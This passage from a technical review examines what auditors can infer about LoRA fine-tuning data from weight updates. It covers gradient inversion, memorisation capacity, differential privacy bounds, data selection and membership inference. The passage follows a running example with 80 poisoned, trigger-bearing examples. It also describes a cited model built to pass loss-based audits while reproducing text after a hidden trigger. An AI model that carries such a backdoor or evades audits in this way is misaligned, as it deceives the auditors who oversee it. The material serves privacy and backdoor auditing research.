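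On LoRA gradients, GIAS often returned images with the patches in the wrong places. Badiya and colleagues therefore had the server prescribe a modified model with trainable position vectors in every layer. The attacker can use the gradients of these vectors, which LoRA's low rank does not restrict, to work out where each patch belongs. The clients know about the change, which slightly improved the model's accuracy. The next table shows the quality of images recovered from a single training step, measured in PSNR (higher is better).

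| Dataset | Attack | Batch of 1 | Batch of 4 | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | GIAS with position gradients | 25.9 | 21.0 | 13.7 | 11.8 |
| CelebA faces | GIAS | 12.5 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 10.6 |
| CelebA faces | GIAS with position gradients | 22.4 | 17.3 | 12.8 | 11.9 |

The attack recovered single images well when it had the extra gradients, but most of that advantage disappeared at a batch size of 16. It recovered even a single face poorly without them. An auditor's situation is closer to this second case, because an ordinary LoRA fine-tune has no such position vectors.

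The results also depended on the adapter's starting values. For single CIFAR-10 images at rank 128, GIAS reached 13.5 decibels with the standard start (A random, B zero) and 15.8 with both matrices random. With position gradients, the figures were 23.5 and 25.9. The headline results match the runs with both matrices random, so they overstate the leakage from a first step under the standard start, where A's gradient is zero.

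Badiya and colleagues then gave each client 16 images and varied the local training from two steps to eight. GIAS scored between 10.8 and 11.0 decibels, and between 13.1 and 13.6 with position gradients. These scores are about as low as for one step on a batch of 16. Most of the damage thus seems to come from mixing 16 images together, and little from the weights moving over a few steps. However, the runs were very short and went through the images at most twice.

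Lowering the rank alone did not stop the attack. At rank 16, position gradients still improved GIAS by 10.7 decibels on single images. This mainly shows how much the additional trainable parameters reveal.

### Many pairs of matrices, one update

An auditor who wants to compare adapters faces another difficulty, because the same weight update can come from infinitely many pairs (B, A). For any invertible r × r matrix R,

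(BR)(R⁻¹A) = BA.

In a rank-1 adapter, doubling B and halving A leaves their product unchanged. For example, if B is the column (3, 4) and A is the row (1, 2, 2), replacing them with (6, 8) and (0.5, 1, 1) changes every number but gives the same product. A classifier trained on the raw numbers would treat the two pairs as different adapters.

Han and colleagues remove the ambiguity by rewriting each update as

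BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ.

Each term has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ, called a singular value. All directions have length 1, and the input directions are perpendicular to one another, as are the output directions. The terms run from strongest to weakest. In the rank-1 example, both pairs give strength 15, output direction (0.6, 0.8) and input direction (1/3, 2/3, 2/3).

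W2T, their method, finds this form without multiplying out the full matrix:

1. Split B into a matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1 and a small r × r matrix, B = Q_B R_B. Do the same for A turned on its side, Aᵀ = Q_A R_A.
2. Multiply the two small matrices to get M = R_B R_Aᵀ, which is also only r × r.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition of M, which supplies the strengths and two small sets of directions.
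4. Multiply those directions by Q_B and Q_A to get the u and v vectors of the full update.

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 16, this takes on the order of 2 million operations, compared with 268 million for multiplying B by A. Flipping the signs of both u and v in a term leaves the product unchanged, so W2T fixes the signs by convention. Terms with equal strengths also have no unique directions.

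Han and colleagues tested whether the standard form makes adapters easier to read. They trained image adapters on subsets of CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and trained classifiers to predict the facial attributes in each subset from the weights alone. They measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks an adapter with the attribute above one without it. Guessing gives 50%. W2T scored 89.6%, while three networks that took the raw matrices as input scored between 49% and 61%. GLNet, a network whose layers account for the ambiguity, scored 89.5%. On text adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, trained on comments labelled with emotions, W2T scored only 61.3% and the others stayed close to 50%. Removing the ambiguity helps, but the subject of the text can still be hard to read from the weights.

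The standard form does not remove the effect of A's random initialization, because it depends only on the product of the adapter's matrices, which still contains directions from A₀. An auditor with a merged fine-tune also can't determine from the standard form which A the developer trained, so even if A₀ were published, the auditor couldn't simply subtract it.

### What the rank of an update says about the data

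The rank of an update is an unreliable measure of how much the model learned. For a LoRA adapter, the maximum rank is a setting that the developer chose. For a full fine-tune, *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) shows that the rank depends heavily on how one measures it.

Altaf fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B on several kinds of text and compared the updates with noise, taken as the difference between two random initialisations of the same model. One measure counts the directions that are at least 1% as strong as the strongest. Another, the stable rank, divides the sum of all squared strengths by the largest squared strength, so it is low when a few directions are much stronger than the rest. The table gives both as a percentage of the maximum possible rank, and the top direction's share of the total squared strength.

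| Update | Directions counted | Stable rank | Share in top direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and answers | 97.3% | 9.7% | 4.2% |
| Wikipedia articles | 97.2% | 9.3% | 4.0% |
| Python code | 97.5% | 9.4% | 3.8% |
| Wikipedia with scrambled word order | 94.1% | 4.2% | 9.0% |
| Noise | 99.6% | 43.6% | 0.6% |

The instruction update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. It therefore looks almost like noise if we simply count its directions, but it is 4.5 times more concentrated than noise by stable rank. A figure such as "97% of full rank" means little without the matching figure for noise.

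Neither measure identifies the data. Instructions, Wikipedia and code gave almost the same values on this model, and scrambled text gave the most concentrated update, though a model can learn little from it beyond word frequencies. The update's directions were more informative. Altaf compared the 16 strongest output directions of pairs of updates, on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random ones 0.02 to 0.04. Two runs on the same kind of data scored 0.26 to 0.32, and runs on different kinds scored 0.20 to 0.22. The gap was wider on a second small model, SmolLM2-360M, where the same kind scored 0.34 to 0.51 and different kinds 0.12 to 0.13. An auditor would therefore learn more by comparing an update's directions with those of known fine-tunes than by relying on its rank.

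A stable rank far below that of noise does not prove that an update is genuine. The released instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was unrelated to the main release of its supposed base model, with a cosine similarity of 0.00 between their weights. Yet the difference between the two had a stable rank of 7.7%, close to the 8.0% that Altaf measured against the correct base and far below the 33.6% for noise. An auditor who subtracts the wrong base model could therefore get a plausible-looking update that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning data. Checking the cosine similarity first would catch the mistake, because it was at least 0.99 for all the ordinary pairs of base and instruction-tuned models in the study.

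Rounding can also distort the count. In OLMo 2, only 13% of the directions from preference training and 3% of those from reinforcement learning were stronger than rounding errors alone could produce. All of these measurements come from full fine-tunes. For a LoRA adapter, a fairer baseline would be the product of two random matrices with the same shapes as B and A.

### Sixteen directions and 2.4 million tokens

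The running example has 224 adapted matrices with 3,584 directions in total, but the span check can't pool all these directions because different layers receive different inputs. In the first attention layer, the query, key and value adapters together provide 48 mixtures of token embeddings. The second layer, which the attack needs to recover word order, also provides 48.

| Text behind the update | Tokens | Rank needed, pooling three adapters |
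|---|---|---|
| One training example | 300 | 100 |
| One batch | 4,800 | Impossible at width 4,096 |
| The whole dataset | 2.4 million | Impossible at width 4,096 |

These figures count every token separately, which is correct for most tokens in the second layer. In the first layer, repeated tokens count only once, but a 300-token example would still normally contain more than 48 different tokens. DAGER's check should therefore fail on this adapter even if the developer had logged the gradient of a single example. Recovery from the finished adapter is harder still, because A₀ is unknown, Adam has altered the updates, and the same 48 mixtures combine the whole dataset.

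The adapter still has 40 million parameters, about 17 for every training token. Its low rank defeats the span check, but it could still have memorised some of the text in a form that only running the model would reveal.

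## How many bits about its training data can an adapter hold?

Researchers can measure how many bits of its training text an adapter has memorised without recovering any of that text. They do this by testing how well the trained model predicts the text.

### Measuring memory by compression

A model that predicts a text well can also compress it. If the model gives the next token a probability of 1/8, arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, needs log₂ 8 = 3 bits to record that token. If training raises the probability to 1/2, one bit is enough. For a whole text x, the code length under a model with weights θ is

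H(x | θ) = −log₂ p(x | θ),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the complete text. This is the ordinary training loss, expressed in bits.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, compare this length with the code length under a reference model, which captures what is predictable about the text without having stored it. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Many Bits Can an Adapter Write?*, apply the same idea to adapters. They define the memorised bits of a training sequence as

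mem(x) = H(x | θ_ref) − min[H(x | θ_ref), H(x | θ̂)],

where θ_ref stands for the reference model and θ̂ for the fine-tuned one. The minimum keeps the result from falling below zero when the fine-tuned model predicts the sequence worse than the reference does. Adding up the results for all training sequences gives the total for the dataset.

With ordinary text, better prediction does not always come from memory. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that states the value of 2¹⁰⁰. A model that has learned to multiply can predict the digits without having stored them.

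Random tokens avoid this problem because they contain nothing to learn except the tokens themselves. Both teams used sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn with equal probability from a set of 2,048. Without memorising the sequences, a model needs an average of at least 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits to encode each one. If a trained model needs only 200 bits for a sequence, it has memorised the other 504.

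Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on such sequences. The models memorised small datasets completely, but with larger ones the total memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, which the team took as the models' capacity. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits stored nothing about the data.

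The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter depends on what the model has to memorise. In a similar experiment in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), small models that memorised random labels stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter. The capacity of adapters therefore has to be measured separately.

### What an adapter can store

Tan and colleagues froze a base model, trained LoRA adapters on random sequences and looked for the same levelling off. The adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, and the figure grew with rank. In an earlier version of the paper, raising the rank from 1 to 16 increased storage from 1.71 to 2.75 bits per trainable parameter on a base model with about two million weights, but did not increase it on one with eight million.

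An adapter's capacity also depends on where it is placed. With about the same number of parameters, adapters on the MLP matrices, which process each position separately, stored 1.5 times as much as adapters on the attention matrices. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, found a similar difference in learning. On Llama-3.1-8B, an attention adapter with 250 million parameters performed worse than an MLP adapter with 240 million.

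An adapter's capacity also depends on the frozen base model. In the earlier version of their paper, Tan and colleagues put the same adapter on several copies of a small model. The adapter memorised 98% of its data on a copy trained on Wikipedia articles, but only 29% on a copy with random weights. Full fine-tuning of the random copy reached 99%, so the data was not too hard to memorise. Tan and colleagues suggest that an adapter can only steer a model along directions the base already supports, and that a trained base supports more of them.

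The next table shows their results for rank-1 adapters on larger pretrained models. Each model's result is from the dataset size that gave the most bits per parameter.

| Base model | Adapter parameters | Random sequences | Share stored after 2,000 steps | Share stored after 16,000 steps | Bits per parameter after 16,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 49,000 | 70 | 0% | 73% | 0.73 |
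| Pythia-160M | 147,000 | 840 | 2% | 26% | 1.05 |
| Pythia-410M | 393,000 | 1,120 | 42% | 66% | 1.32 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 550,000 | 3,200 | 28% | 54% | 2.22 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,154,000 | 6,400 | 13% | 51% | 2.00 |

The Pythia adapters fall below the range of 2.0 to 3.4, but all these figures are lower bounds. A pretrained model has learned to predict natural language, so it initially predicts random tokens poorly. Qwen2.5-0.5B starts at 1,068 bits for an average random sequence, 364 more than the 704 bits required by a code that treats all 2,048 tokens as equally likely. The formula counts no memory until training has removed that excess. With 6,400 sequences, training brought none below 704 bits, so the measured memory was zero even though the adapter had learned the general statistics of random tokens.

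Adapters stored more when they were trained longer. With 64 sequences per step, the Qwen2.5-0.5B adapter stored about twice as much after 16,000 steps (320 passes over its data) as after 2,000 steps (40 passes). In the earlier version's tests on small models, training for 40,000 steps instead of 16,000 increased the amount stored by 10 to 24%. The developer in the running example makes only three passes over the data, so the adapter will probably store far less than its capacity.

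### Supervised training and training on rewards

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies the correct answer and training raises its probability directly. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and a program scores them. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement learning method, samples several answers to each prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

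Tan and colleagues compared the two by training rank-4 adapters on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for three passes over the same prompts. In some records, the correct answer was a secret, a random eight-digit number that appeared in no prompt, so the model could later produce it only from memory. There are 90 million eight-digit numbers that do not begin with zero, so identifying one takes log₂ 90,000,000 ≈ 26.4 bits.

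| Training method | Records containing the secret | Bits of the secret stored | Bits still missing | Chance of producing it in one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 1 | 4.5 | 21.9 | About 1 in 4 million |
| Supervised | 16 | 23.8 | 2.6 | About 1 in 6 |
| GRPO | 1 or 16 | 0 | 26.4 | 1 in 90 million |

The last column converts the missing bits into a probability, assuming a secret is stored exactly as well as the average one. Supervised training on a single record makes the number about 23 times more likely, which is a clear trace but little help to someone guessing it. Training on sixteen records makes it easy to recover.

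GRPO stores nothing partly because a reward can only reinforce an answer the model has already produced. The program gave a reward of 1 for the right number and 0 for anything else. With eight attempts per prompt, the model would almost never hit a particular number out of 90 million, so all its answers scored the same and training did not favor any of them. But in the earlier version, Tan and colleagues tried two-digit secrets, which the model could hit by chance. It learned the task to 90% accuracy under GRPO but still did not store the secrets.

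The earlier version also shows that supervised training stores little when the answer is already predictable. One task was to find a value in the prompt. With the secrets included, the adapter saved roughly 5,000 more bits on the training answers than its performance on new questions would explain. Leaving out the records with secrets reduced this excess to almost nothing.

Thinking Machines argue on theoretical grounds that reinforcement learning needs so little storage because the model learns roughly one bit from each answer that gets a single score, however long the answer is. If the developer in the running example had used GRPO with eight answers per prompt, 8,000 prompts and three passes would produce 192,000 answers, and so roughly 192,000 bits. This estimate covers only information about the reward. The gradients also depend on the prompts, and neither the argument nor the experiment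 with secret answers rules out the possibility that prompts leave traces in the weights.

### What this means for rare poisoned examples

Each of the 80 poisoned examples in the running example occurs once in the dataset, like a secret in a single record. If the adapter stores the wording specific to each example to a similar degree, it will hold about a sixth of that information, and an auditor will have little chance of reproducing the full text.

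All 80 examples also contain the same trigger phrase and lead to the same kind of answer, so training reinforces this combination 240 times over three epochs, compared with 48 times for a secret in 16 records. The shared pattern should therefore leave a much stronger trace than the wording of any one example, and auditors most need to find that pattern.

The trigger itself may still be hard to recover. The secrets were answers that the model learned to write, whereas a trigger is part of the prompt. If the loss counts only the response, the model learns to recognise the trigger, which can take far less information than reproducing it. For example, a model could respond to one rare word in a ten-word trigger and ignore the other nine. The response to the trigger is more like the secrets, especially if it is a fixed sentence that the base model would hardly ever produce.

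### Room for the running example's text

At 2 bits per parameter, the low end of the range measured by Tan and colleagues, the adapter in the running example has room for

40 million × 2 = 80 million bits,

or 10 megabytes, about an eighth of the adapter's file size.

Real text is predictable enough to need far fewer than 15 bits per token. At an assumed 3 bits, the dataset's 2.4 million tokens contain

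2.4 million × 3 = 7.2 million bits,

which is 9% of the adapter's room. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* uses the same figure for what a model can learn from a token during most of pretraining. Thinking Machines put the typical loss at only about 1 bit per token. By that estimate, the text would need 2.4 million bits. Even random tokens, at 15 bits each, would need only 36 million.

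The largest adapter in the table of pretrained models had 1.2 million parameters, so applying the results to one with 40 million is a considerable extrapolation. But capacity would become an obstacle only below 0.18 bits per parameter, about a quarter of the lowest figure in that table. The adapter's size therefore does not rule out recovery of the whole dataset.

In a smaller model with a smaller adapter, three passes left about 17% of a secret that appeared in one record. If the same share of ordinary text remained here, the adapter would hold about 1.2 million of the 7.2 million bits. This is a rough guess, because the share may differ with a larger model and adapter, and it will vary with the learning rate and the kind of text.

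### Why stored text can still be out of reach

To measure memorised bits, researchers run the model on the true text and record the probabilities it assigns. An auditor who doesn't have the text must search for it. Suppose a 300-token example contains 900 bits and the adapter has stored half of them, leaving 450. Even if the auditor started the model in exactly the right place, the chance of sampling the whole text would be 2⁻⁴⁵⁰, or about 1 in 10¹³⁵. The stored bits would make the example much more probable than a similar text that was not in the data, but they would not be enough for the auditor to recover it by sampling.

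In some cases, Morris and colleagues could identify the training examples of models trained on web text by their low loss, with an F1 score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect, but could not get the models to complete a single one correctly. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) tested how often a private detail must appear in the training data before a model can complete it. They trained rank-16 adapters on texts containing email addresses and phone numbers, then gave each model the words that came before the private detail. Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B completed at least half of the details that had appeared ten times, while Gemma-3-1B reached that level only at 50 repetitions.

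Stored bits are a better guide to what can leak than the number of parameters. In the earlier version of their paper, Tan and colleagues planted secrets in documents and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on them. Raising the adapter's rank from 4 to 16 hardly changed the stored bits or how easily they could pick out the secrets from 10,000 alternatives. Raising it from 16 to 64 increased the stored bits by half, and the secrets that appeared most often then ranked first. These results make a connection between stored bits and leakage plausible, but they cover too few configurations to establish a general rule.

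A low number of memorised bits can also be misleading. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) prove that a text can be fully extractable from a model even when every test based on the model's loss on that text finds nothing. Such a model gives the text no unusual probability in its normal context but reproduces it word for word after a reserved trigger. They built a language model that does this, and standard audits passed it as clean. Building one requires control over the training run, which someone who only adds documents does not have. The developer does have it, so an auditor who distrusts the developer can't take a low reading as proof that the adapter contains no training text.

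### A limit that applies to every method

Differential privacy limits what anyone can reconstruct, auditors included. Training is ε-differentially private if changing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. In practice, developers usually meet a slightly weaker condition by clipping each example's gradient and adding random noise. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) considers an adversary who knows every record except one. If this adversary could guess the missing record with probability κ before seeing the model, the chance afterwards is at most κe^ε. The bound also holds for anyone who knows less. At ε = 5, the chance of guessing an eight-digit secret rises from 1 in 90 million to at most about 1 in 600,000. Che and colleagues extend this kind of bound to someone who can send a language model any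 number of prompts and then make several guesses. With one guess, the chance of finding that secret stays below 1% for any ε up to about 13.7. Long texts are harder to guess than short numbers, so even weaker privacy can protect them. *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli, 2026) uses a related privacy measure, ρ, and shows that a model reveals at most ρ nats (about 1.44ρ bits) about one record. For linear regression, it also gives an attack that works once ρ is well above the number of dimensions in the data.

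These guarantees protect one record at a time. For something that k records share, the simplest bound grows to κe^(kε), which is too large to be a useful limit at ε = 5 with 80 poisoned examples. Differential privacy could therefore hide the wording of each poisoned example without guaranteeing that the trigger they share stays hidden. In practice, it may hide more than the bound guarantees, since Noor and colleagues extracted none of the private details at ε = 5, even those repeated 50 times. However, *LoRA-Leak* (2025) reports that private fine-tuning of Llama 2 took 7 to 31 times as long and noticeably reduced performance even at ε = 10. The developer in the running example clipped no gradients and added no noise, so no such bound protects that dataset.

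## Can auditors identify the training documents or their proportions from two checkpoints?

An auditor who can't reconstruct the training text from a weight update may still be able to recognise it among candidate documents. Given the base and fine-tuned models, they can take documents from a public corpus, or samples from likely sources, and test which fit the update. Researchers turned to this approach after reconstruction from final weights had worked on small image classifiers but not on language models.

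### Reconstruction from trained classifiers

Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, recovered training images from a finished network without any gradients or earlier checkpoints. They relied on a theorem about the end of training. Suppose a ReLU network separates two classes, and training continues long after it classifies every example correctly. Under certain conditions, the direction of its weights then approaches a solution of

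θ = λ₁y₁∇Φ(θ; x₁) + … + λₙyₙ∇Φ(θ; xₙ).

Here Φ(θ; x) is the network's output for input x, ∇Φ is how fast that output changes with each weight, and yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the class. The multipliers λᵢ are never negative, and they are zero for every example except those on the margin, the ones closest to the boundary between the classes.

The equation contains only the final weights, so it doesn't matter how they changed during training. The attacker guesses the inputs and multipliers, measures the gap between the two sides of the equation, and adjusts the guesses to shrink it. Haim and colleagues tested this on networks with three fully connected layers, trained for a million epochs on 500 images, such as photographs of animals and vehicles. They ran 100 searches with 1,000 guessed images each and found dozens of close matches to training images. But they identified the matches by comparing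 the guesses with the true images, which an auditor doesn't have. Recovery also worked only for images on the margin and became harder with more training data.

*Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extended the method to more than two classes and to other loss functions. According to *ImpMIA* (2025), such attacks still work only on simple models and with at most a few thousand examples.

Several things keep the method from carrying over to language models:

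- The theorem assumes a network without skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Language models use them throughout.
- It also assumes that training drives the loss towards zero, whereas the developer in the running example stops after three epochs.
- The equation describes all of a model's weights, and in a fine-tuned model these mostly reflect pretraining. Haim and colleagues got better reconstructions when the starting weights were small.
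- The search changes pixels gradually, but text consists of separate tokens. For the running example, a continuous guess would have 9.8 billion unknowns, and the adapter supplies only 40 million numbers to match.

Recovery doesn't require all of the theorem's conditions. Haim and colleagues also recovered images from a network with bias terms in every layer, which the theorem doesn't cover. They left text to future work.

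More fundamentally, many datasets can satisfy the same equation. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky et al., 2025) proves this for two-layer ReLU networks by splitting and merging examples. An example at 4 with multiplier 2 contributes exactly as much as examples at 3 and 5 with multiplier 1 each, as long as all three activate the same neurons. If the training data do not span the whole input space, some solutions place every example arbitrarily far from every true one.

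Experiments by Refael and colleagues suggest that the attack needs outside knowledge to find the true solution. On synthetic data, searches that started at different distances from the origin satisfied the equation about equally well, but the quality of their reconstructions varied widely. When the team shifted every pixel value in the training photographs by a large constant unknown to the attacker, reconstruction failed completely. An auditor of text has strong outside knowledge, because every input must consist of tokens from a known vocabulary. But the team leaves language models as an open question, so it is unknown whether that knowledge would be enough.

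### Selecting documents that explain the update

ImpMIA avoids the search for unknown inputs by checking which examples in a pool of candidates best satisfy the end-of-training conditions. Morris and colleagues, in their work on approximating training data from weights, also select instead of reconstructing, but they use the weight update. Their method, SELECT, works as follows:

1. Take a large public corpus and label each document with the fine-tuned model. If that model sorts news by topic, the label is the topic it assigns.
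2. Create stand-ins for the missing checkpoints by mixing the base and fine-tuned weights in different proportions, much as some gradient inversion attacks do.
3. Compute the weight change that each labelled document calls for at these checkpoints. To save computation, use only the model's last layer and compress the result to 4,096 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the angles between gradients.
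4. Pick the document whose weight change points most nearly along the weight update. Then keep adding whichever document brings the sum of all the picks closest to that direction.

The sum matters because the best individual matches tend to resemble one another. Suppose the update points along (1, 1). Two near-identical documents call for (3, 1) each, and a third calls for (0, 2). Ranked one by one, the two similar documents come first, but their sum, (6, 2), points away from the update. One of them together with the third gives (3, 3), which matches its direction exactly. (The formula printed in the paper simply adds up inner products, which would give the same picks as ranking documents one by one. The method's advantage presumably depends on comparing directions, as in this example.)

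Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium on 10,000 AG News articles, which fall into four topics. They then used SELECT to choose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages and trained a new model on those. They repeated the test with ordinary next-token training on Llama 3.2 3B, this time measuring perplexity, which is 2 if the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The table also gives the transport distance between the selected and true data, which is how far the sentence embeddings of one set would have to move to match those of the other.

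| Data for the new model | AG News: accuracy | AG News: distance | Llama 3.2 3B: perplexity | Llama 3.2 3B: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 65.6% | 1.11 | 3.31 | 1.331 |
| Best matches ranked one by one | 48.0% | 1.11 | 9.93 | 1.329 |
| Documents with the lowest perplexity | 63.0% | 1.06 | 2.76 | 1.331 |
| SELECT | 80.1% | 1.07 | 2.30 | 1.329 |
| True data | 88.3% | – | 2.01 | – |

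SELECT closed more than half of the gap between random documents and the true data in both tests. But on DBPedia, which has 14 classes, it raised accuracy only from 40% to 60%, far below the 88% for the true data. On the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, choosing the documents with the lowest perplexity did about as well as SELECT (2.63 against 2.61), so using gradients made almost no difference there.

The labels also account for much of the accuracy. Random Wikipedia passages with the fine-tuned model's labels gave 65.6% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing among four topics. The labels contain information about what the model learned, whatever text they are attached to.

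SELECT still works when the original fine-tune used Adam, although Adam breaks the span check. When the original Llama 3.2 1B fine-tune used plain gradient steps, the new model reached a perplexity of 1.97, compared with 2.15 under Adam and 2.44 under AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Random documents gave 3.42. Adam changes the update's exact entries, but the update's overall direction evidently remains informative. In the running example, the adapter leaves the model's output layer unchanged, so an auditor would have to change SELECT to use gradients from the adapted matrices.

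### Equivalent data and actual data

SELECT finds data with a similar effect on the model, which need not be the data the developer used. In the AG News test, it could not have found the true data because the corpus contained only Wikipedia passages. Accuracy rose by 14 points, while the distance to the true articles fell only from 1.11 to 1.07. On Llama 3.2 3B, the distance was 1.329 for both SELECT and the one-by-one ranking, although one selection gave a perplexity of 2.30 and the other 9.93. The distance can fall much further, as it did in a separate test, where it reached 0.685 when Morris and colleagues replaced all the selected documents with true ones.

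Accuracy depended heavily on the corpus, but a wrong corpus could do almost as well as the right one. On the AG News task, accuracy ranged from 36.3% with film reviews to 81.8% with AG News itself, and Wikipedia passages gave 79.2%. An auditor who gets a good result from a corpus therefore can't conclude that the developer used it. A bad result is somewhat more informative, since the true source gave the best accuracy in all three tasks Morris and colleagues compared.

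Morris and colleagues also mixed some of the true training data into the corpus. As its share grew from about 10% to 90%, accuracy rose and the distance fell. They suggest an adversary may be able to locate leaked training data this way. The trend is weak evidence for that, because random picks would also include more true documents as the share grew.

An auditor can learn from equivalent data what subject a fine-tune covered or what task it was for, but such data is much less useful for finding a backdoor. Morris and colleagues judged equivalence by performance on ordinary test inputs, where a backdoored model behaves normally. In the running example, the 7,920 clean examples would probably pass such a test as a substitute for all 8,000.

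### Estimating the proportions of sources

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the fine-tuning data came from each of several known sources. The auditor needs both checkpoints and some samples from each candidate source, but not the training documents.

The method, WARP, first creates 15 interpolated checkpoints between the base and fine-tuned weights. At each one, it computes the gradient g of every sample and measures how far a training step on that sample would move the model towards the fine-tuned weights:

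m = ⟨−g, v⟩ / ‖v‖,

where v is the difference between the fine-tuned weights and the checkpoint. After rescaling the scores at each checkpoint to run from 0 to 1, it averages them by source. The result is a table with one row per source and one column per checkpoint.

A readout then turns the table into proportions. The simpler readout averages each row and applies a softmax, which converts the averages into positive shares that add up to 1. Averages of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 could become shares of 67%, 24% and 9%, or 37%, 33% and 30%, depending on a constant called the temperature. The other readout is a small neural network that learns how scores relate to proportions from test models fine-tuned on known mixtures.

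For each of four datasets, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and the smallest GPT-2 on 40 mixtures of 5,000 examples each. The next table gives the mean absolute error of the estimated shares, so 0.05 means they were off by five percentage points on average. The WARP rows show the best interpolation rule for each model.

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for all sources | 0.154 | 0.154 |
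| Membership inference on the samples | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP with softmax | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP with trained readout | 0.046 | 0.104 |
| Trained readout on real checkpoints | 0.074 | 0.121 |

WARP with the trained readout had the lowest average error on both BERT and GPT-2, but membership inference was more accurate on two of the four datasets for each model. For GPT-2 on the ten-topic Yahoo dataset, WARP's error was 0.063, barely better than the 0.069 from assuming equal shares. Real checkpoints gave worse estimates than interpolated ones, which Huang and colleagues attribute to noise in the real training path.

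The "sources" in these experiments were the classes of a single dataset, such as news topics or star ratings. Real sources, such as code and medical dialogues, might be easier to distinguish because they differ more. But the models were far smaller than the one in the running example, and each experiment used 32 test models to train the readout. Huang and colleagues expect that short fine-tunes that use little compute would be enough for these test models, and they leave larger models to future work.

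### Testing whether a document was in the data

Membership inference is the most direct way to identify training documents. It requires candidate texts, but an accurate test doesn't confuse a training document with another that would have had the same effect.

Training texts are hard to identify because a fine-tuned model also improves on new text of the same kind. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, measured this on Pythia-2.8B after three epochs on 10,000 texts. Fine-tuning lowered the loss per token by 0.393 on the training texts and by 0.331 on unseen texts from the same distribution. The largest improvements were on words typical of the subject, and these occurred about equally often in both groups. Their attack, which compares the original and fine-tuned models over short stretches of text, detected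 an average of 14.6% of training texts across eleven datasets at a false-positive rate of 1%.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) presents EZ-MIA, an attack that tests whether a text was in the fine-tuning data. It uses only the positions where the fine-tuned model's top guess for the next token is wrong. Training pushes hardest on tokens that the model gives a low probability, so these positions should show the clearest trace of training. At each one, EZ-MIA compares the log-probability of the correct token under the two checkpoints. It then divides the sum of the increases by the sum of the decreases. If the changes are +0.6, +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, the score is 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3. Changes of +0.3, +0.1, −0.3 and −0.1 give a score of 1, which is weaker evidence of membership. The attack runs each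 model once per text and needs no training.

One of their experiments closely matches the running example. It used Llama 2 7B with a rank-16 adapter and 10,000 training texts, though these were only 128 tokens long. The table gives the share of training texts detected in XSum, a collection of news articles.

| Model | Fine-tuning | At 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
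| GPT-2 | Full | 82.6% | 33.1% |
| GPT-2 | LoRA | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 XL | Full | 98.6% | 96.1% |
| GPT-2 XL | LoRA | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | Full | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | LoRA | 17.6% | 4.3% |

An auditor who already has the candidate texts can thus identify almost all of those used in a full fine-tune of a large model. With LoRA, the auditor misses most of them, and the share detected depends on the data. With the same adapter settings on Llama 2 7B, EZ-MIA detected 46.7% of AG News texts but only 9.4% of Wikipedia texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. *LoRA-Leak* tested fifteen other attacks on LoRA fine-tunes of Llama 2 and reached an AUROC of 0.765 on AG News, compared with 0.961 for EZ-MIA. The settings differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

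Auditors can also train a detector, because they can fine-tune as many test models as they like and know what went into each. In *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on ten models fine-tuned on three text collections each. On models and datasets not used in its training, the classifier detected 37.5% of training texts at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 23.0% for EZ-MIA. It worked even better on language models with different designs, such as Mamba, which has no attention layers. Variety in the training data mattered more than volume. With 18,000 samples in total, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.860 when they came from 30 combinations of model and dataset, and 0.796 when they all came from one.

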